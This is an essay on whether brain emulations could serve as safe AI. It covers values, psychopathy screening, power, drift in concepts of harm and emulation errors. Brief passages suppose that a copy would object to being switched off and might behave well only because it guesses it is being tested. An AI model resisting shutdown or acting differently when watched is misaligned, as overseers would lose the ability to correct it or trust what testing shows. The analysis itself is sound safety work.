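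The main weakness for everyone else is that a copy could be devoted to its original and still endanger them. Wyeth says he doesn't believe in "human values" in general, and that his proposal aims only to match a machine to one person. Other people's safety depends on how much that person cares about them.

The "more steps" in his title are a way to proceed without scanning technology. Engineers would train a program to predict what a person does next, giving it recordings from the person's brain to make the task easier. They would then supply older and older recordings, so that the program had to work out the person's decisions instead of reading them from the recordings.

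A known problem with this approach is that predicting a person can be harder than being that person, so the program might become something cleverer that only imitates the person. Wyeth hopes that the recordings would make prediction easy enough to avoid this. He would also start with an untrained program, so that if the approach failed, the resulting program probably wouldn't be much cleverer than the person. Still, the program would only be a simulation unless training happened to reproduce the brain's internal processes, so the case for trusting an exact copy doesn't automatically apply to it.

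### Are a person's values all in the brain?

Some critics say copying a brain wouldn't copy the person's values, because values also depend on having a body. People value love and trust partly because their bodies are fragile and they need one another's care. A mind in a computer can't starve or catch a disease, so the critics expect it to have different concerns, even if every neuron matches. They add that a person behaves very differently on cocaine or alcohol, even though the brain is the same.

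The example of drugs doesn't help the critics much. Cocaine changes behaviour by changing what happens in the brain, so it is evidence that values do depend on the brain. But the critics are right that a brain's behaviour also depends on what reaches it from outside. In Sandberg and Bostrom's equation, *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, signals from the body are part of the input *I*. A copy could have the right starting state *x* and the right rule *f*, and still behave badly because its simulated body supplied the wrong *I*. For example, if the body never sent the signals that normally calm a person after a fright, the copy might stay frightened and lash out.

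People who are paralysed from the neck down love their families and keep their promises, so these values don't require working limbs. But paralysed people still have hormones, a heartbeat and an appetite, and nobody has evidence about how someone would behave with no signals from a body at all. An exact copy would need a simulated body good enough to supply every signal that affects thought or behaviour.

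The critics' point about needs is harder to answer, but it mostly concerns what happens later. When the copy is switched on, it has the attachments that the person formed over decades in a body. People who suddenly become rich don't immediately stop loving their friends, even though they no longer need their friends' help.

### People are not safe by default

If the copy inherits a person's values, it inherits the bad ones too. Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, calls it "dangerously false" to assume that copies must be aligned with human values because they have them. Joseph Stalin had human desires and was still dangerous to the people he ruled. Dearnaley says people invented locks and the police because they aren't naturally aligned with one another.

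In his view, an aligned machine would have no selfish desires. It would want only what was best for the people it served, and would look after itself only so that it could keep helping them. Even very good parents aren't that selfless. He concludes that nobody could be trusted with superhuman abilities, and that people need to build an aligned AI first, to police the copies. This reverses Salamon and Shulman's plan, in which the copies come first and make the AI safe.

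Dearnaley's argument refutes the idea that a copy would be safe simply because it was human, but it gives less reason to worry about the first day. He accepts that laws control people with ordinary abilities, if imperfectly, and an exact copy running at normal speed would have only ordinary abilities. Eth similarly points out that the world already has billions of human-level minds and none of them has taken it over. Neither point would be reassuring if the copy became much more powerful. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that even one copy could turn into a vast population of very fast thinkers.

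Dearnaley also sets a higher standard than the safety argument needs. The argument requires only someone who won't do serious harm, and many fairly selfish people seem to fit that description.

### How common are dangerous personalities?

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes a lack of remorse, shallow emotions and deceitfulness. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies covering 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5 percent had psychopathy. The estimate was 1.2 percent among studies that used the PCL-R, the most respected measure. An assessor using the PCL-R interviews the person, checks their records and scores 20 items. A total of 30 or more out of 40 usually counts as psychopathy. Many of the other studies used questionnaires that people filled in about themselves.

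*Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (2022) notes that some earlier studies reported much higher rates, up to 21 percent in some groups. Sanz-García and colleagues think most of the evidence suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree. If so, any cut-off is partly a convention, which makes the differences between studies less surprising.

The lower figure may be the wrong one for choosing whom to copy. The psychologist Robert Hare developed the PCL-R with prisoners, and several of its items are about criminal history. Someone with a psychopathic personality and a clean record could therefore score below the cut-off. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley argued in the 1940s that such people exist and may never commit a crime. Screening for harmless candidates would be most likely to miss these people.

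If *p* is the share of people with psychopathy, the chance that a group of *n* people chosen at random includes at least one is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

For ten people, this is about 11 percent with the lower estimate and 37 percent with the higher one. Screening would help. Suppose that a test correctly rejects 90 percent of people with psychopathy and wrongly rejects 5 percent of everyone else. Among those who pass, the share with psychopathy is:

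*0.1p ÷ (0.1p + 0.95(1 − p))*

With the lower estimate, about one in 780 people who passed would have psychopathy, and a group of ten who passed would have about a 1 percent chance of including someone who has it. With the higher estimate, the figures are about one in 200 and 5 percent. The test's accuracy is invented, however, and real candidates would have a strong reason to cheat.

Screening for psychopathy also wouldn't remove most of the people who might do harm. Brutal governments have never had much trouble finding ordinary people to staff their prisons and armies.

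### Does power make people worse?

Many people believe that power corrupts. If it does, a powerful copy of someone who was harmless all their life might be dangerous. Psychologists have tried to test whether power corrupts by giving people a little power, or by asking them to remember a time when they had some.

Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003), in *From Power to Action*, found that power made people more likely to act. In a mock game of blackjack, people with power over a group's work asked for a card more often than people without that power. In another experiment, people who had been thinking about power were more likely to do something about an annoying fan. These actions were harmless, but a greater readiness to act could be dangerous in someone with bad aims.

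A better-known 2006 study by Galinsky and other colleagues reported that power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. That would matter more for safety, but the result has not been well supported by repeat experiments. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a catalogue of such experiments, lists one attempt, by a large project called Many Labs 3, as a failure. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried again in person and online. They found an odds ratio of 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33, so their data are consistent with no effect or a moderate effect in either direction.

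Other results are mixed:

- In *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, researchers repeated an experiment with 295 people instead of the original 113. They didn't find the original effect on behaviour. People with power over others relied on stereotypes less than people who were merely free from others' control, but neither group differed significantly from people in the control condition.
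- In five experiments with 1,305 people, described in *When those who know do share*, power didn't make people less willing to share information.
- In an experiment on honesty, described in *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior*, people were more honest when power was more evenly balanced. Those who had held power before were more inclined to be dishonest in order to gain or keep it.
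- Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues (2017), in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed*, repeated a study that had linked higher social class to unethical behaviour. They found the link in the first of their four attempts but not in the other three. Class isn't the same as power, but people often cite such studies to show that privilege corrupts.

In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) explain the failures by arguing that asking people to remember having power works differently depending on how easily the memory comes to mind. That may be true, but an effect this delicate would be weak evidence of how someone would handle real power.

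The laboratory evidence that power corrupts is therefore weak. But that is little reason to think great power is safe, because a student who has just remembered being captain of a team is in a very different position from a copy that nobody can easily stop.

Historical autocrats are a more relevant case. Dearnaley notes that very few have served their people well, but he admits that they may be a biased sample. Copying gentle people would avoid much of the danger if ruthless people are just more likely to seize power, but it would help much less if power itself makes people ruthless. Historians can't easily separate these explanations because rulers aren't chosen at random.

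### Whose brain should engineers copy?

In *Whole Brain Emulation as a Building Block for AGI*, John (2016) asks whose brain the engineers would use, since everyone has flaws in how they reason and make decisions. He has bipolar disorder and says his own brain would be a bad choice.

An obvious answer is to choose someone who has never seriously hurt anyone. But people build up such records while they live under laws, depend on others and have limited power. A simple model shows why this matters. Let *b* be what a person would gain from a harmful act, *c* how much it would trouble their conscience, and *d* what it would cost them in other ways, such as prison or lost friends. The person does harm only if:

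*b > c + d*

Suppose two people could each gain 10 from a theft, and the expected penalty is *d* = 8. The first has a strong conscience, with *c* = 12, and the second a weak one, with *c* = 4. Neither steals, because *c* + *d* is more than 10 for both (20 and 12), so their records look the same. If *d* falls to zero, only the second person steals.

A copy might have a much lower *d* than the original person. It wouldn't need an employer or a doctor in the usual way, and courts might not know how to punish it. It might also have a much higher *b*, because it could have opportunities that no person has had. On its first day *d* could still be high, since the staff could switch it off, but then some of the good behavior that people expected to come from the copy's conscience would come from the threat of being switched off.

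The best candidates would be people who did the right thing when *d* was close to zero, for example by returning money that nobody knew they had or treating people well when they couldn't complain. Good evidence of such behavior is rare because these situations usually have few witnesses.

Testing the copy could provide some of the missing evidence. Testers could use Salamon's method of restarting a copy from the same state to give it hundreds of chances to do something harmful, with no sign that anyone was watching. But a copy of an intelligent person would probably guess that it was being tested and might behave well for that reason, so the testers still wouldn't know how much of its good behaviour came from conscience.

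Eth is fairly optimistic about who would be copied. He argues that most people would prefer to copy someone more ethical than themselves, especially while the technology was new and the public was debating whom to copy. He accepts that unethical people might pay to have themselves copied, and that companies might later choose copies for how much money they made, which wouldn't guarantee that the copies were harmless.

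Another answer is to copy many people. In *A world of competing human emulations*, a discussion of Wyeth's proposal, a critic worries that perfect copies of some very cruel people would threaten everyone. Wyeth replies that he would copy more than ten people at first, and perhaps everyone eventually. If some turned out to be "evil sociopaths", the others would have to band together and enforce rules, as people do now.

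This would bring back some of the outside pressure that keeps people harmless, because each copy would have to answer to the others. But a group is also more likely than a single copy to include someone dangerous. By the estimates above, a group of 100 randomly chosen people has a 70 to 99 percent chance of including at least one with psychopathy. The plan therefore depends on the others restraining that person, which they could do only while no copy was much more powerful than the rest. Another participant in the discussion doubts that this balance would last, since copying could create bigger differences in power than ever before.

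Wyeth also suggests choosing the first people to copy for their ability to think about philosophical questions. A critic answers that such a group wouldn't represent humanity and that many people would oppose it. Eth would choose people from diverse cultures, which might reduce that opposition but would make it harder to agree on what counts as ethical.

### Safer than what?

A copy could be a better choice than the alternatives even if it weren't perfectly safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers it plausible that AI systems trained with current methods have strange motives that people don't understand. People would at least know whose motives a copy had, and would have decades of evidence about that person.

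The advantage is smaller than it looked when Eth wrote in 2017. Carlsmith points out that developers now train AI on huge amounts of human writing, so a system learns early what people mean by honesty or helpfulness, and nobody has to define these ideas from scratch. He adds that a system can understand them without being motivated by them. A copy of an honest person would also be motivated to be honest.

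But Carlsmith also argues that an AI doesn't need perfect values if it follows instructions safely and refuses chances to seize power. Many researchers also want AI systems to let people correct them or shut them down. People are not a good model for this because, as Carlsmith observes, they generally resist being killed or brainwashed, even though they aren't trying to wipe out humanity.

The comparison therefore depends on what the machine is for. In a talk in December 2025, Carlsmith said that making anyone an all-powerful ruler of the universe is a "dicey game", whether the ruler is a human or an AI. A copy's human values wouldn't be enough for that job. For a research job with limited access and close supervision, a carefully chosen copy could well be safer than an AI with unknown motives, because its colleagues would have a much better idea of what it wanted. But even a copy of a very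 kind person would probably object if they tried to switch it off.

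## Would its idea of harm stay the same?

The copy's idea of harm would probably change somewhat, because people's ideas of harm change through life and an exact copy would learn as a person does. Nobody could therefore guarantee that a copy of a harmless person would stay harmless. But that doesn't mean it would probably become dangerous, since most adults' values change slowly and, on average, move towards more concern for other people.

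### Why an exact copy can change

The objection runs like this:

1. An exact copy learns from experience in the same way as the person.
2. Experience can change what a person counts as harm.
3. So experience can change what the copy counts as harm.
4. A mind whose idea of harm has changed may do things it once refused to do because they were harmful.
5. So an exact copy of a harmless person may become harmful.

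The first three steps are hard to fault. An exact copy starts in the same state as the person and changes by the same rules, but copying doesn't determine what happens to it afterward.

Suppose engineers start two identical copies of one person on the same day. One goes to work for a children's hospital and the other for a debt collector. By evening they have different memories, and after ten years they may disagree about whether it is cruel to evict a family. Neither copy is faulty, because the original person could have become either one.

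The last two steps depend heavily on the word "may". A kind woman of 40 may be cruel by 50, but that would be very surprising. To judge the objection, we need to know how much people's ideas of harm usually change, and in which direction.

### What exactly changes?

A gentle person could do something harmful after a change in what they count as harm, how much they mind causing it, or what they believe causes it.

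Take Ruth, who looks after her elderly father. He is unsteady on his feet but likes to walk to the shops alone. Ruth could lock the front door and have a quiet afternoon, but she thinks it would be wrong to shut him in. As in the earlier example of theft, but with no penalty to fear, she would lock it only if her gain, *b*, were greater than the cost to her conscience, *c*. A simple formula for *c* is:

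*c = w × (h − p × k)*

Here *h* is how much harm she thinks she would do by locking him in, *p* is the chance she gives to a bad fall if he goes out, *k* is how bad she thinks a fall would be, and *w* is how much she minds harming him. Let *b* be 2 and *k* be 50. The other numbers are also invented:

| | *w* | *h* | *p* | *c* | Ruth's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 6 | 0.05 | 3.5 | Leaves the door open |
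| Her concept of harm changes | 1 | 4 | 0.05 | 1.5 | Locks it |
| She minds harm less | 0.5 | 6 | 0.05 | 1.75 | Locks it |
| Her beliefs change | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 1 | Locks it |

Ruth's concept of harm changes if she stops thinking of lost freedom as a harm in itself and counts only her father's boredom and loneliness. She might instead still think that shutting him in harms him, but mind it less after years of broken sleep. Or she might decide, after two of his friends break their hips, that a fall is twice as likely as she had thought.

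A neighbour would see the same locked door whatever Ruth's reason for locking it, but what would persuade her to open it depends on the reason. If she had overestimated her father's risk of falling, a doctor could show her better figures. The figures wouldn't help if she had stopped caring or no longer believed that losing his freedom could harm him. She might also be right that he was likely to fall, in which case her new belief would be an improvement.

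A copy of Ruth that ran a care home could change in any of these ways, and it could lock many more doors than Ruth could.

### What happens when harm becomes rare?

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on shifting concepts, published in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). In the experiment closest to moral judgement, 84 Harvard students played members of a board that decides whether studies on human volunteers may go ahead. Each student read 240 short proposals and approved or rejected them one at a time.

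The team had already asked other people to rate how ethical the proposals were. Some were harmless, such as asking volunteers to list the cities they would most like to visit. Some were plainly unethical, such as asking them to lick a frozen piece of human faeces. Others were ambiguous, such as giving volunteers a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching.

For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the rest, that share began to fall after the 96th proposal and ended at about 4 percent. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals than they had been at the start, while the first group didn't change.

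The same thing happened with colours. The team showed 21 students a series of dots that ranged from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, the students began to call some purple dots blue. In further experiments, people did this even when the team told them that blue dots would become rarer or offered them money to be consistent.

When blue dots became *more* common, people called fewer of the in-between dots blue. This result is more worrying for safety because, if concepts of harm work the same way, a copy that lived among cruel people might gradually stop noticing mild cruelty. But Levari and colleagues tested this direction only with colours, so the result may not apply to harm.

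The experiments are also limited evidence of how a person's idea of harm might change over a whole life. The students made hundreds of quick judgements with nothing at stake, and the change was in how they judged ambiguous cases. Becoming stricter or more lenient about an itching study is a much smaller change than coming to approve of torture.

People don't always widen a concept when examples become rare. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people spot cancerous cells, searchers typically become less willing to say they have found something when it is rare. The direction of this shift can depend on whether they learn, after each answer, if they were right. This is a problem for moral judgement because no one can supply the correct answer after each decision.

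Some widening is also sensible. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers may have answer to why you’re never satisfied* (2018), Gilbert gives the example of an emergency room doctor, who can reasonably treat a sprained wrist as urgent on a quiet night even though it would have to wait on a busy one.

### Do whole societies change their idea of harm?

In a 2016 paper, the psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. His examples were abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. The paper drew him into political arguments he hadn't expected, as McBain (2022) describes in *How “trauma” became a front in the culture war*. Haslam (2020) stresses that he meant the term as a description, not a criticism.

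Bullying is a clear case. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* explains that in the 1970s the word referred to intentional, repeated aggression among children towards someone less powerful. People now also apply it to adults at work, shunning and online intimidation, as well as to milder behaviour, including single or unintentional acts.

Researchers have since looked for the trend in large collections of text and tried to measure it in individuals. In *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, McGrath and Haslam (2020) wanted to find out how much people living at the same time differ in what they count as harm. They wrote 40 very short stories, ten each about possible cases of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. In one, a 15-year-old boy moves to another state with his family and finds it hard to make friends. Readers rate from 1 to 6 how strongly they agree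 that this is an example of trauma.

In three studies with about 1,000 people in total, those with broader concepts of harm tended to be more concerned about others, to have more negative emotions, and to be more politically liberal. All these links were weak to moderate. Harper reports in *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?* that people across the political spectrum have broad concepts when the subject matters to their own side.

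These results show that decent people can disagree a lot about what harm is. They are weaker evidence that one person's idea of harm will change. A society's idea of bullying can widen without anyone changing their mind, because young people with a broad concept replace old people with a narrow one.

Haslam's term "concept creep" also refers only to concepts that widen. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* points out that a concept could in theory shrink until it no longer covered mild cases. A copy that came to count fewer things as harm would be the more obvious danger, but this research gives little reason to expect that change.

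There may be an indirect danger, though. In *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023) gave 1,819 Americans examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment that were mild, severe or a mixture of both. They concluded that a concept seems less serious when it includes milder cases. A copy that counted more and more things as harm might therefore come to care less about each of them. In Ruth's terms, a rise in *h* for small matters could lower *w* for everything.

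### How stable are adults' values?

Researchers have to question the same people repeatedly over many years to see whether individuals change. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, used seven surveys conducted between 2008 and 2020 of 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start. Participants rated how important ideals such as being helpful, having an exciting life or keeping their family secure were to them, and the team grouped the answers into nine values.

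For each person, the team compared the order of the nine values in 2008 with the order in 2020. A score of 1 means the two orders were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated. The average score was 0.61. The order changed least among people born between 1946 and 1964, who averaged 0.64, and most among young adults, born between 1980 and 1992, who averaged 0.48.

Some of this apparent change is probably just noise, since people don't fill in a questionnaire the same way twice. The team also measured whether people who cared more than others about a value in one year still did so in a later year. Over 12 years the average correlation was 0.44, which sounds low, but over the first year alone it was only 0.53. If people's values barely change in one year, most of the shortfall from 1 must come from the questionnaire. A rough correction is to divide one figure by the other:

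0.44 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 0.83

By this estimate, people's values kept most of their relative position over the 12 years. The estimate would be lower if values actually changed much in the first year.

Some participants' values changed much more than the average. A quarter of participants scored below 0.47 for the order of their values, and the lowest score was −0.97, so one person's order almost reversed. That person may have misread the questions or answered carelessly. But engineers who copied a single person would care more about how often real reversals happen than about the average, and that frequency can't be determined from this study. The study may even underestimate it, because only 24 percent of the people first surveyed answered all seven times, and those whose lives changed most may have been more likely to drop out.

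The direction of change is more reassuring. The youngest group came to care more about the people close to them and about people in general, and less about power. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in Germany among 1,209 highly educated peace activists followed over 18 years and 19,566 members of the general population followed over 26 years. As people got older, they placed more importance on concern for others and respect for tradition and order, and less on success and power. All the values changed up to about the age of 40.

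If a copy aged in the same way, it would on average become a little safer. But people may change like this partly because they have children or their bodies weaken, and a copy might not experience either. The evidence is also thin for such a large question. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, a later study, found only two earlier papers that took a true lifespan approach to adults' values, the Dutch and German ones.

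These surveys have another weakness directly relevant to the objection, because they measure how important people think it is to be helpful, but not what they count as helping. Ruth could give "helpful" the highest score both before and after she began locking the door. So although the studies are reasonable evidence about how much people care, they are poor evidence about their concept of harm.

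### Would the person see it coming?

Someone who volunteered to be copied might sincerely promise never to change how they think about hurting people, but they could still be wrong. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) argues that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change.

For their study of values, the team asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of ten values, such as success and security. Some then answered again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years. The team compared the predictions of people of one age with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. The younger people predicted less change than the older people remembered. The gap was smaller among older participants but still existed among those over 50.

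To check whether the older people had exaggerated how much they had changed, the team used a separate survey in which 3,808 Americans had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where a higher score means less change, the real change scored 0.52. In the team's own study of personality, remembered change scored 0.51 and predicted change 0.65. People seem to have remembered past change fairly accurately but predicted too little future change. The team did not do this check for values.

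In *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, Christian Jarrett (2013) doubts the result, partly because the team never followed anyone to see whether their own prediction came true. He also repeats an objection about guessing. Suppose a man knows that he will become either much more outgoing or much more shy, but not which. His best guess for his future score is his present one, even though he is certain to change. The team had tried to address this by asking another 1,163 people directly how much they would change "as a person", and again people expected less change than others remembered. Jarrett thinks this only partly answers the objection.

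Either way, the prediction is of little use to engineers. If people underestimate how much they will change, their promises are unreliable. If they predict no change only because they can't tell how they will change, engineers have no better idea of what the copy's idea of harm will become.

### Does a new idea of harm make someone dangerous?

Ruth became more dangerous to her father when her concept of harm narrowed. The concept could also widen, as the students' concept of an unethical study did. She might start to count every bruise and lonely afternoon as harm. She might then fit handrails and walk to the shops with him, or lock him in to protect him from bruises.

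Whether the copy would be careful or tyrannical depends largely on whether it still considers coercion a harm, and how serious a harm. Someone who counts more things as harm, including interference in other people's lives, will tend to be careful, but someone who counts more injuries and risks while giving no weight to freedom may become a tyrant despite meaning well.

There is some evidence that people accept more coercion when they see more harm. In a reply to Haslam, Niemi and Young (2016) explain his worry by noting that people making moral judgments tend to see a harmful act as something one party does to another, so if they identify more victims, they will also identify more perpetrators to punish.

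*Political censorship feels acceptable when ideas seem harmful and false* (2025) reports five studies of when people want to silence their opponents. In one, an exercise based on sharing personal experiences made students less inclined to see controversial speakers' ideas about guns as harmful and false, which made them less willing to censor those speakers. In another, Americans were less willing to censor opponents on abortion who based their views on having been victims than opponents who cited scientific findings.

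Wanting to censor a speaker is much less serious than violence, and most people who want to do it can't. Good Authority's *What we learned about free speech in 2025* notes that American law allows the government to restrict speech only to prevent imminent lawless action, while ordinary people use much broader definitions of harm. The legal definition stays narrow even when people come to see more speech as dangerous.

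A new idea of harm would make a copy dangerous only if it had changed greatly and for the worse, the copy acted on it, and nobody could stop the copy. Studies of people suggest that large changes are uncommon in settled adults and that changes are usually not for the worse. They don't show that people could stop a copy, which might have more power than anyone in those studies.

### How could anyone tell learning from corruption?

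Some changes in a person's idea of harm are improvements. John Newton captained English slave ships in the 1750s, and in 1788 he published a pamphlet condemning the slave trade. As a captain, he had seen the suffering but had not thought that he was wronging people. An exact copy of the young Newton that never changed its mind would have kept trading in human beings with a fairly clear conscience.

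A copy that could never change its concept of harm would keep the original's moral mistakes forever. People who want a safe copy should therefore want it to learn as Newton did without becoming corrupt, and they need a way to tell learning from corruption.

One possible test is to ask whether the original person would approve of the change. That would catch a gentle person's copy that had turned cruel, but it could also block progress, since the young Newton might well have rejected the old Newton's views. Asking the copy is even less useful, because a corrupt mind usually approves of itself.

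A compromise is to ask whether the original would approve after seeing the same evidence and having time to think about it. This is better, but the answer depends on the order in which things happen. If the copy changes slightly every year, and each year's version has good reasons, by its own standards, to accept the next change, then after a hundred years it might believe things that would horrify the original. Testers may miss this if they compare each version with the one before, but always comparing it with the original may stop the copy from learning much.

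Testers could look instead at what caused the change. A person who gives up a cruel practice after listening to its victims has changed for a reason. The students who became stricter about ambiguous proposals had no such reason, because only the number of bad proposals around them had changed. Tiredness, flattery and self-interest can also change people's minds without giving them any evidence. For example, if Ruth decides that her father doesn't really mind being locked in, and this gives her a quiet afternoon, self-interest may have changed her mind.

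This test is useful, but minds are bad at applying it to themselves. When Levari and colleagues warned people that blue dots would become rarer, those people's judgements shifted anyway. Someone else would have to examine the copy's reasons, and a copy of a clever person would probably give very convincing ones.

Another check is to ask the people affected. Ruth could ask her father about the door, and Newton could have asked the people in the hold. Their objections wouldn't settle every case, because a thief also objects to being caught and a toddler objects to being vaccinated. But when a mind decides that something no longer counts as harm and everyone affected disagrees, that is good evidence of corruption.

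None of these tests gives a certain answer, partly because philosophers disagree about what harm is. A change in beliefs is the easiest to judge because testers can compare what Ruth thinks about falls with the medical evidence, but they can't measure how much her father's freedom is worth.

### How good are the odds?

The safety argument's third premise, that a copy of a harmless person stays harmless, is not guaranteed. People can change their idea of harm for the worse, an exact copy could do the same, and nobody has a reliable test for detecting such a change.

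The premise could still be true of most copies, most of the time. Suppose that in any given year there is a small chance *q* that a copy changes enough to do serious harm. The chance that it is still harmless after *n* years is:

*(1 − q)ⁿ*

Nobody knows what *q* is. If it were one in a thousand, the copy's chance of lasting ten years would be 99 percent, its chance of lasting a century about 90 percent and its chance of lasting a thousand years 37 percent. If copies changed independently, a hundred of them working for ten years would face the same total risk as one working for a thousand. The formula also assumes that *q* stays the same. In the Dutch and German studies, people's values changed less after early adulthood, so *q* might fall as the copy got older, at least if it lived an ordinary life.

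The objection is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants to put one copy permanently in charge of something important, because even a tiny yearly risk eventually adds up to a large one. If a copy of a settled, kind adult does a few years of supervised research, it is only a modest problem. Employers accept the same kind of risk whenever they hire someone, since a human employee's idea of harm can change too. Any other machine that keeps learning could change in the same way.

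## What if the copy is slightly wrong, or lives as no person has lived?

A slightly wrong copy could pass for the original for weeks and then gradually become someone else. Its makers might not notice in time, because memory, speech and skill are easy to test, while the worst errors may be in how the copy learns. Even a copy without errors would live as software, and nobody knows what that would do to a person.

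### Why the errors might show up late

On its first day, a copy relies almost entirely on the rules for its neurons' fast electrical activity. Its memories of school and its way of telling a joke depend on synapses that the scan has already recorded, which it only has to use. The rules for changing synapses have barely had time to take effect. After a year they will have altered synapses throughout the brain, and the effects of any mistake in them will have accumulated.

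The fast activity also seems to tolerate damage better than learning does. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, but a sedative or lack of sleep can make it harder to form new memories. So a copy with somewhat faulty update rules could still hold a sensible conversation.

The copy's surroundings partly determine whether the fault stays small. Let *T* be a person's trust in strangers, the share of strangers they expect to be friendly. A friendly encounter raises *T* by *a*(1 − *T*), and an unfriendly one lowers it by *bT*. In the original person, *a* and *b* are equal. In the copy, *b* is 10 percent larger than *a* because the model slightly overestimates the effect of bad experiences.

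If 80 percent of strangers are friendly whatever the copy does, its trust settles where the rises and falls balance:

*0.8 × a(1 − T) = 0.2 × bT*

The original's trust settles at 0.8 and the copy's at about 0.78, a difference that nobody would notice.

But strangers may be friendlier to people who trust them. Suppose that the share who are friendly is equal to *T* itself. The average change from one encounter is then:

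*T × a(1 − T) − (1 − T) × bT = −(b − a) × T(1 − T)*

This is zero for the original but negative for the copy, so the copy's trust keeps falling. If *a* is 0.002 and the copy has 50 encounters a day, its trust falls from 0.8 to about 0.79 after a week, 0.39 after six months and 0.09 after a year.

These numbers are invented, and feedback in real life is rarely this strong, since many people are friendly to grumpy people. But a week of tests would reveal almost nothing about this fault, because an ordinary bad mood would affect the results more than the fault would.

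### What a pill can do

Experiments that give volunteers drugs to alter their brain chemistry provide some evidence of how small physical changes affect moral behaviour. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (Crockett, Clark and colleagues, 2010) describes a test of citalopram, a common antidepressant that strengthens the effects of the neuromodulator serotonin. According to NEJM Clinician, the volunteers were 24 healthy people. They considered dilemmas such as whether it is acceptable to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. On citalopram, they were less likely to accept harming one person to save many than on a placebo or a drug that acts on a different neuromodulator.

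Siegel and Crockett explain in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (2013) that almost all of this effect came from volunteers who scored high for empathy. If errors in a model work the same way, the same fault could noticeably alter one person's copy and leave another's almost unchanged. Engineers then couldn't assume that a method that had worked for one person was safe for everyone.

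These dilemmas were imaginary, and *Normal Human Variation*, a paper on the ethics of human enhancement, warns against reading too much into the answers. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) used real money and real electric shocks. In 172 choices, each volunteer weighed varying amounts of money for themselves against varying numbers of mildly painful shocks, which would go either to them or to an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and put it into effect.

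The team described the choices with an equation. Leaving out an adjustment for people's dislike of losses, it is:

*ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs*

Here Δ*V* is how much more attractive one option is than the other, Δ*m* is the extra money it offers, Δ*s* is the extra shocks, and *κ* is how much the person minds the shocks. Someone with a *κ* of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit. As *κ* approaches 1, a person would give up more and more money to prevent a single shock. The options are equally attractive when Δ*m*/Δ*s* = *κ*/(1 − *κ*), which is the price the person puts on one shock.

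Among 89 volunteers, those who took a single dose of citalopram put a much higher price on shocks than those who took a placebo:

| Who would receive the shock | Price per shock on placebo | Price per shock on citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | 35p | 60p |
| A stranger | 44p | 73p |

In a separate group of 86, some volunteers took levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. People on a placebo were more reluctant to shock the stranger than themselves, but those on levodopa showed no clear difference and gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the whole experiment. This effect was weaker than citalopram's. Neither drug changed people's pain thresholds.

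These findings matter for emulation because a single pill can hardly have rewired anyone's brain in a few hours. It changed the brain's chemistry, which electron microscopes mostly don't show. A team that guessed wrongly about a person's serotonin receptors might therefore make a copy that cared less, or more, about other people's pain than the original did. But the shocks were mild, the drugs didn't make anyone a torturer, and the experiment can't show what the same change would do over many years.

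A longer experiment comes closer to testing a faulty update rule. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, 32 people took a similar antidepressant for at least three weeks and 34 took a placebo. The drug reduced the influence of rewards and penalties on people's later choices. A copy with a fault like this might remember a telling-off well but learn less from it.

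### What brain injuries change

Brain injuries can alter people's moral judgements while leaving their intelligence intact. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six adults with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This area, low behind the forehead, is important for emotions such as compassion and guilt. The patients' intelligence was mostly normal, and other research suggests that people with such injuries still know the usual moral rules. But clinical interviews and reports from their families showed that most of the six had very little empathy, embarrassment or guilt.

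The team compared the patients' answers to 50 imaginary scenarios with those of 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Some were easy, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. All six patients said no, as nearly everyone else did. The groups differed on 13 harder scenarios, such as whether to smother a baby to save a number of people. The patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. Across all 21 scenarios that involved direct personal harm, the odds were 2.8 and 3.3 times as high. These figures are rough because the study had only six patients.

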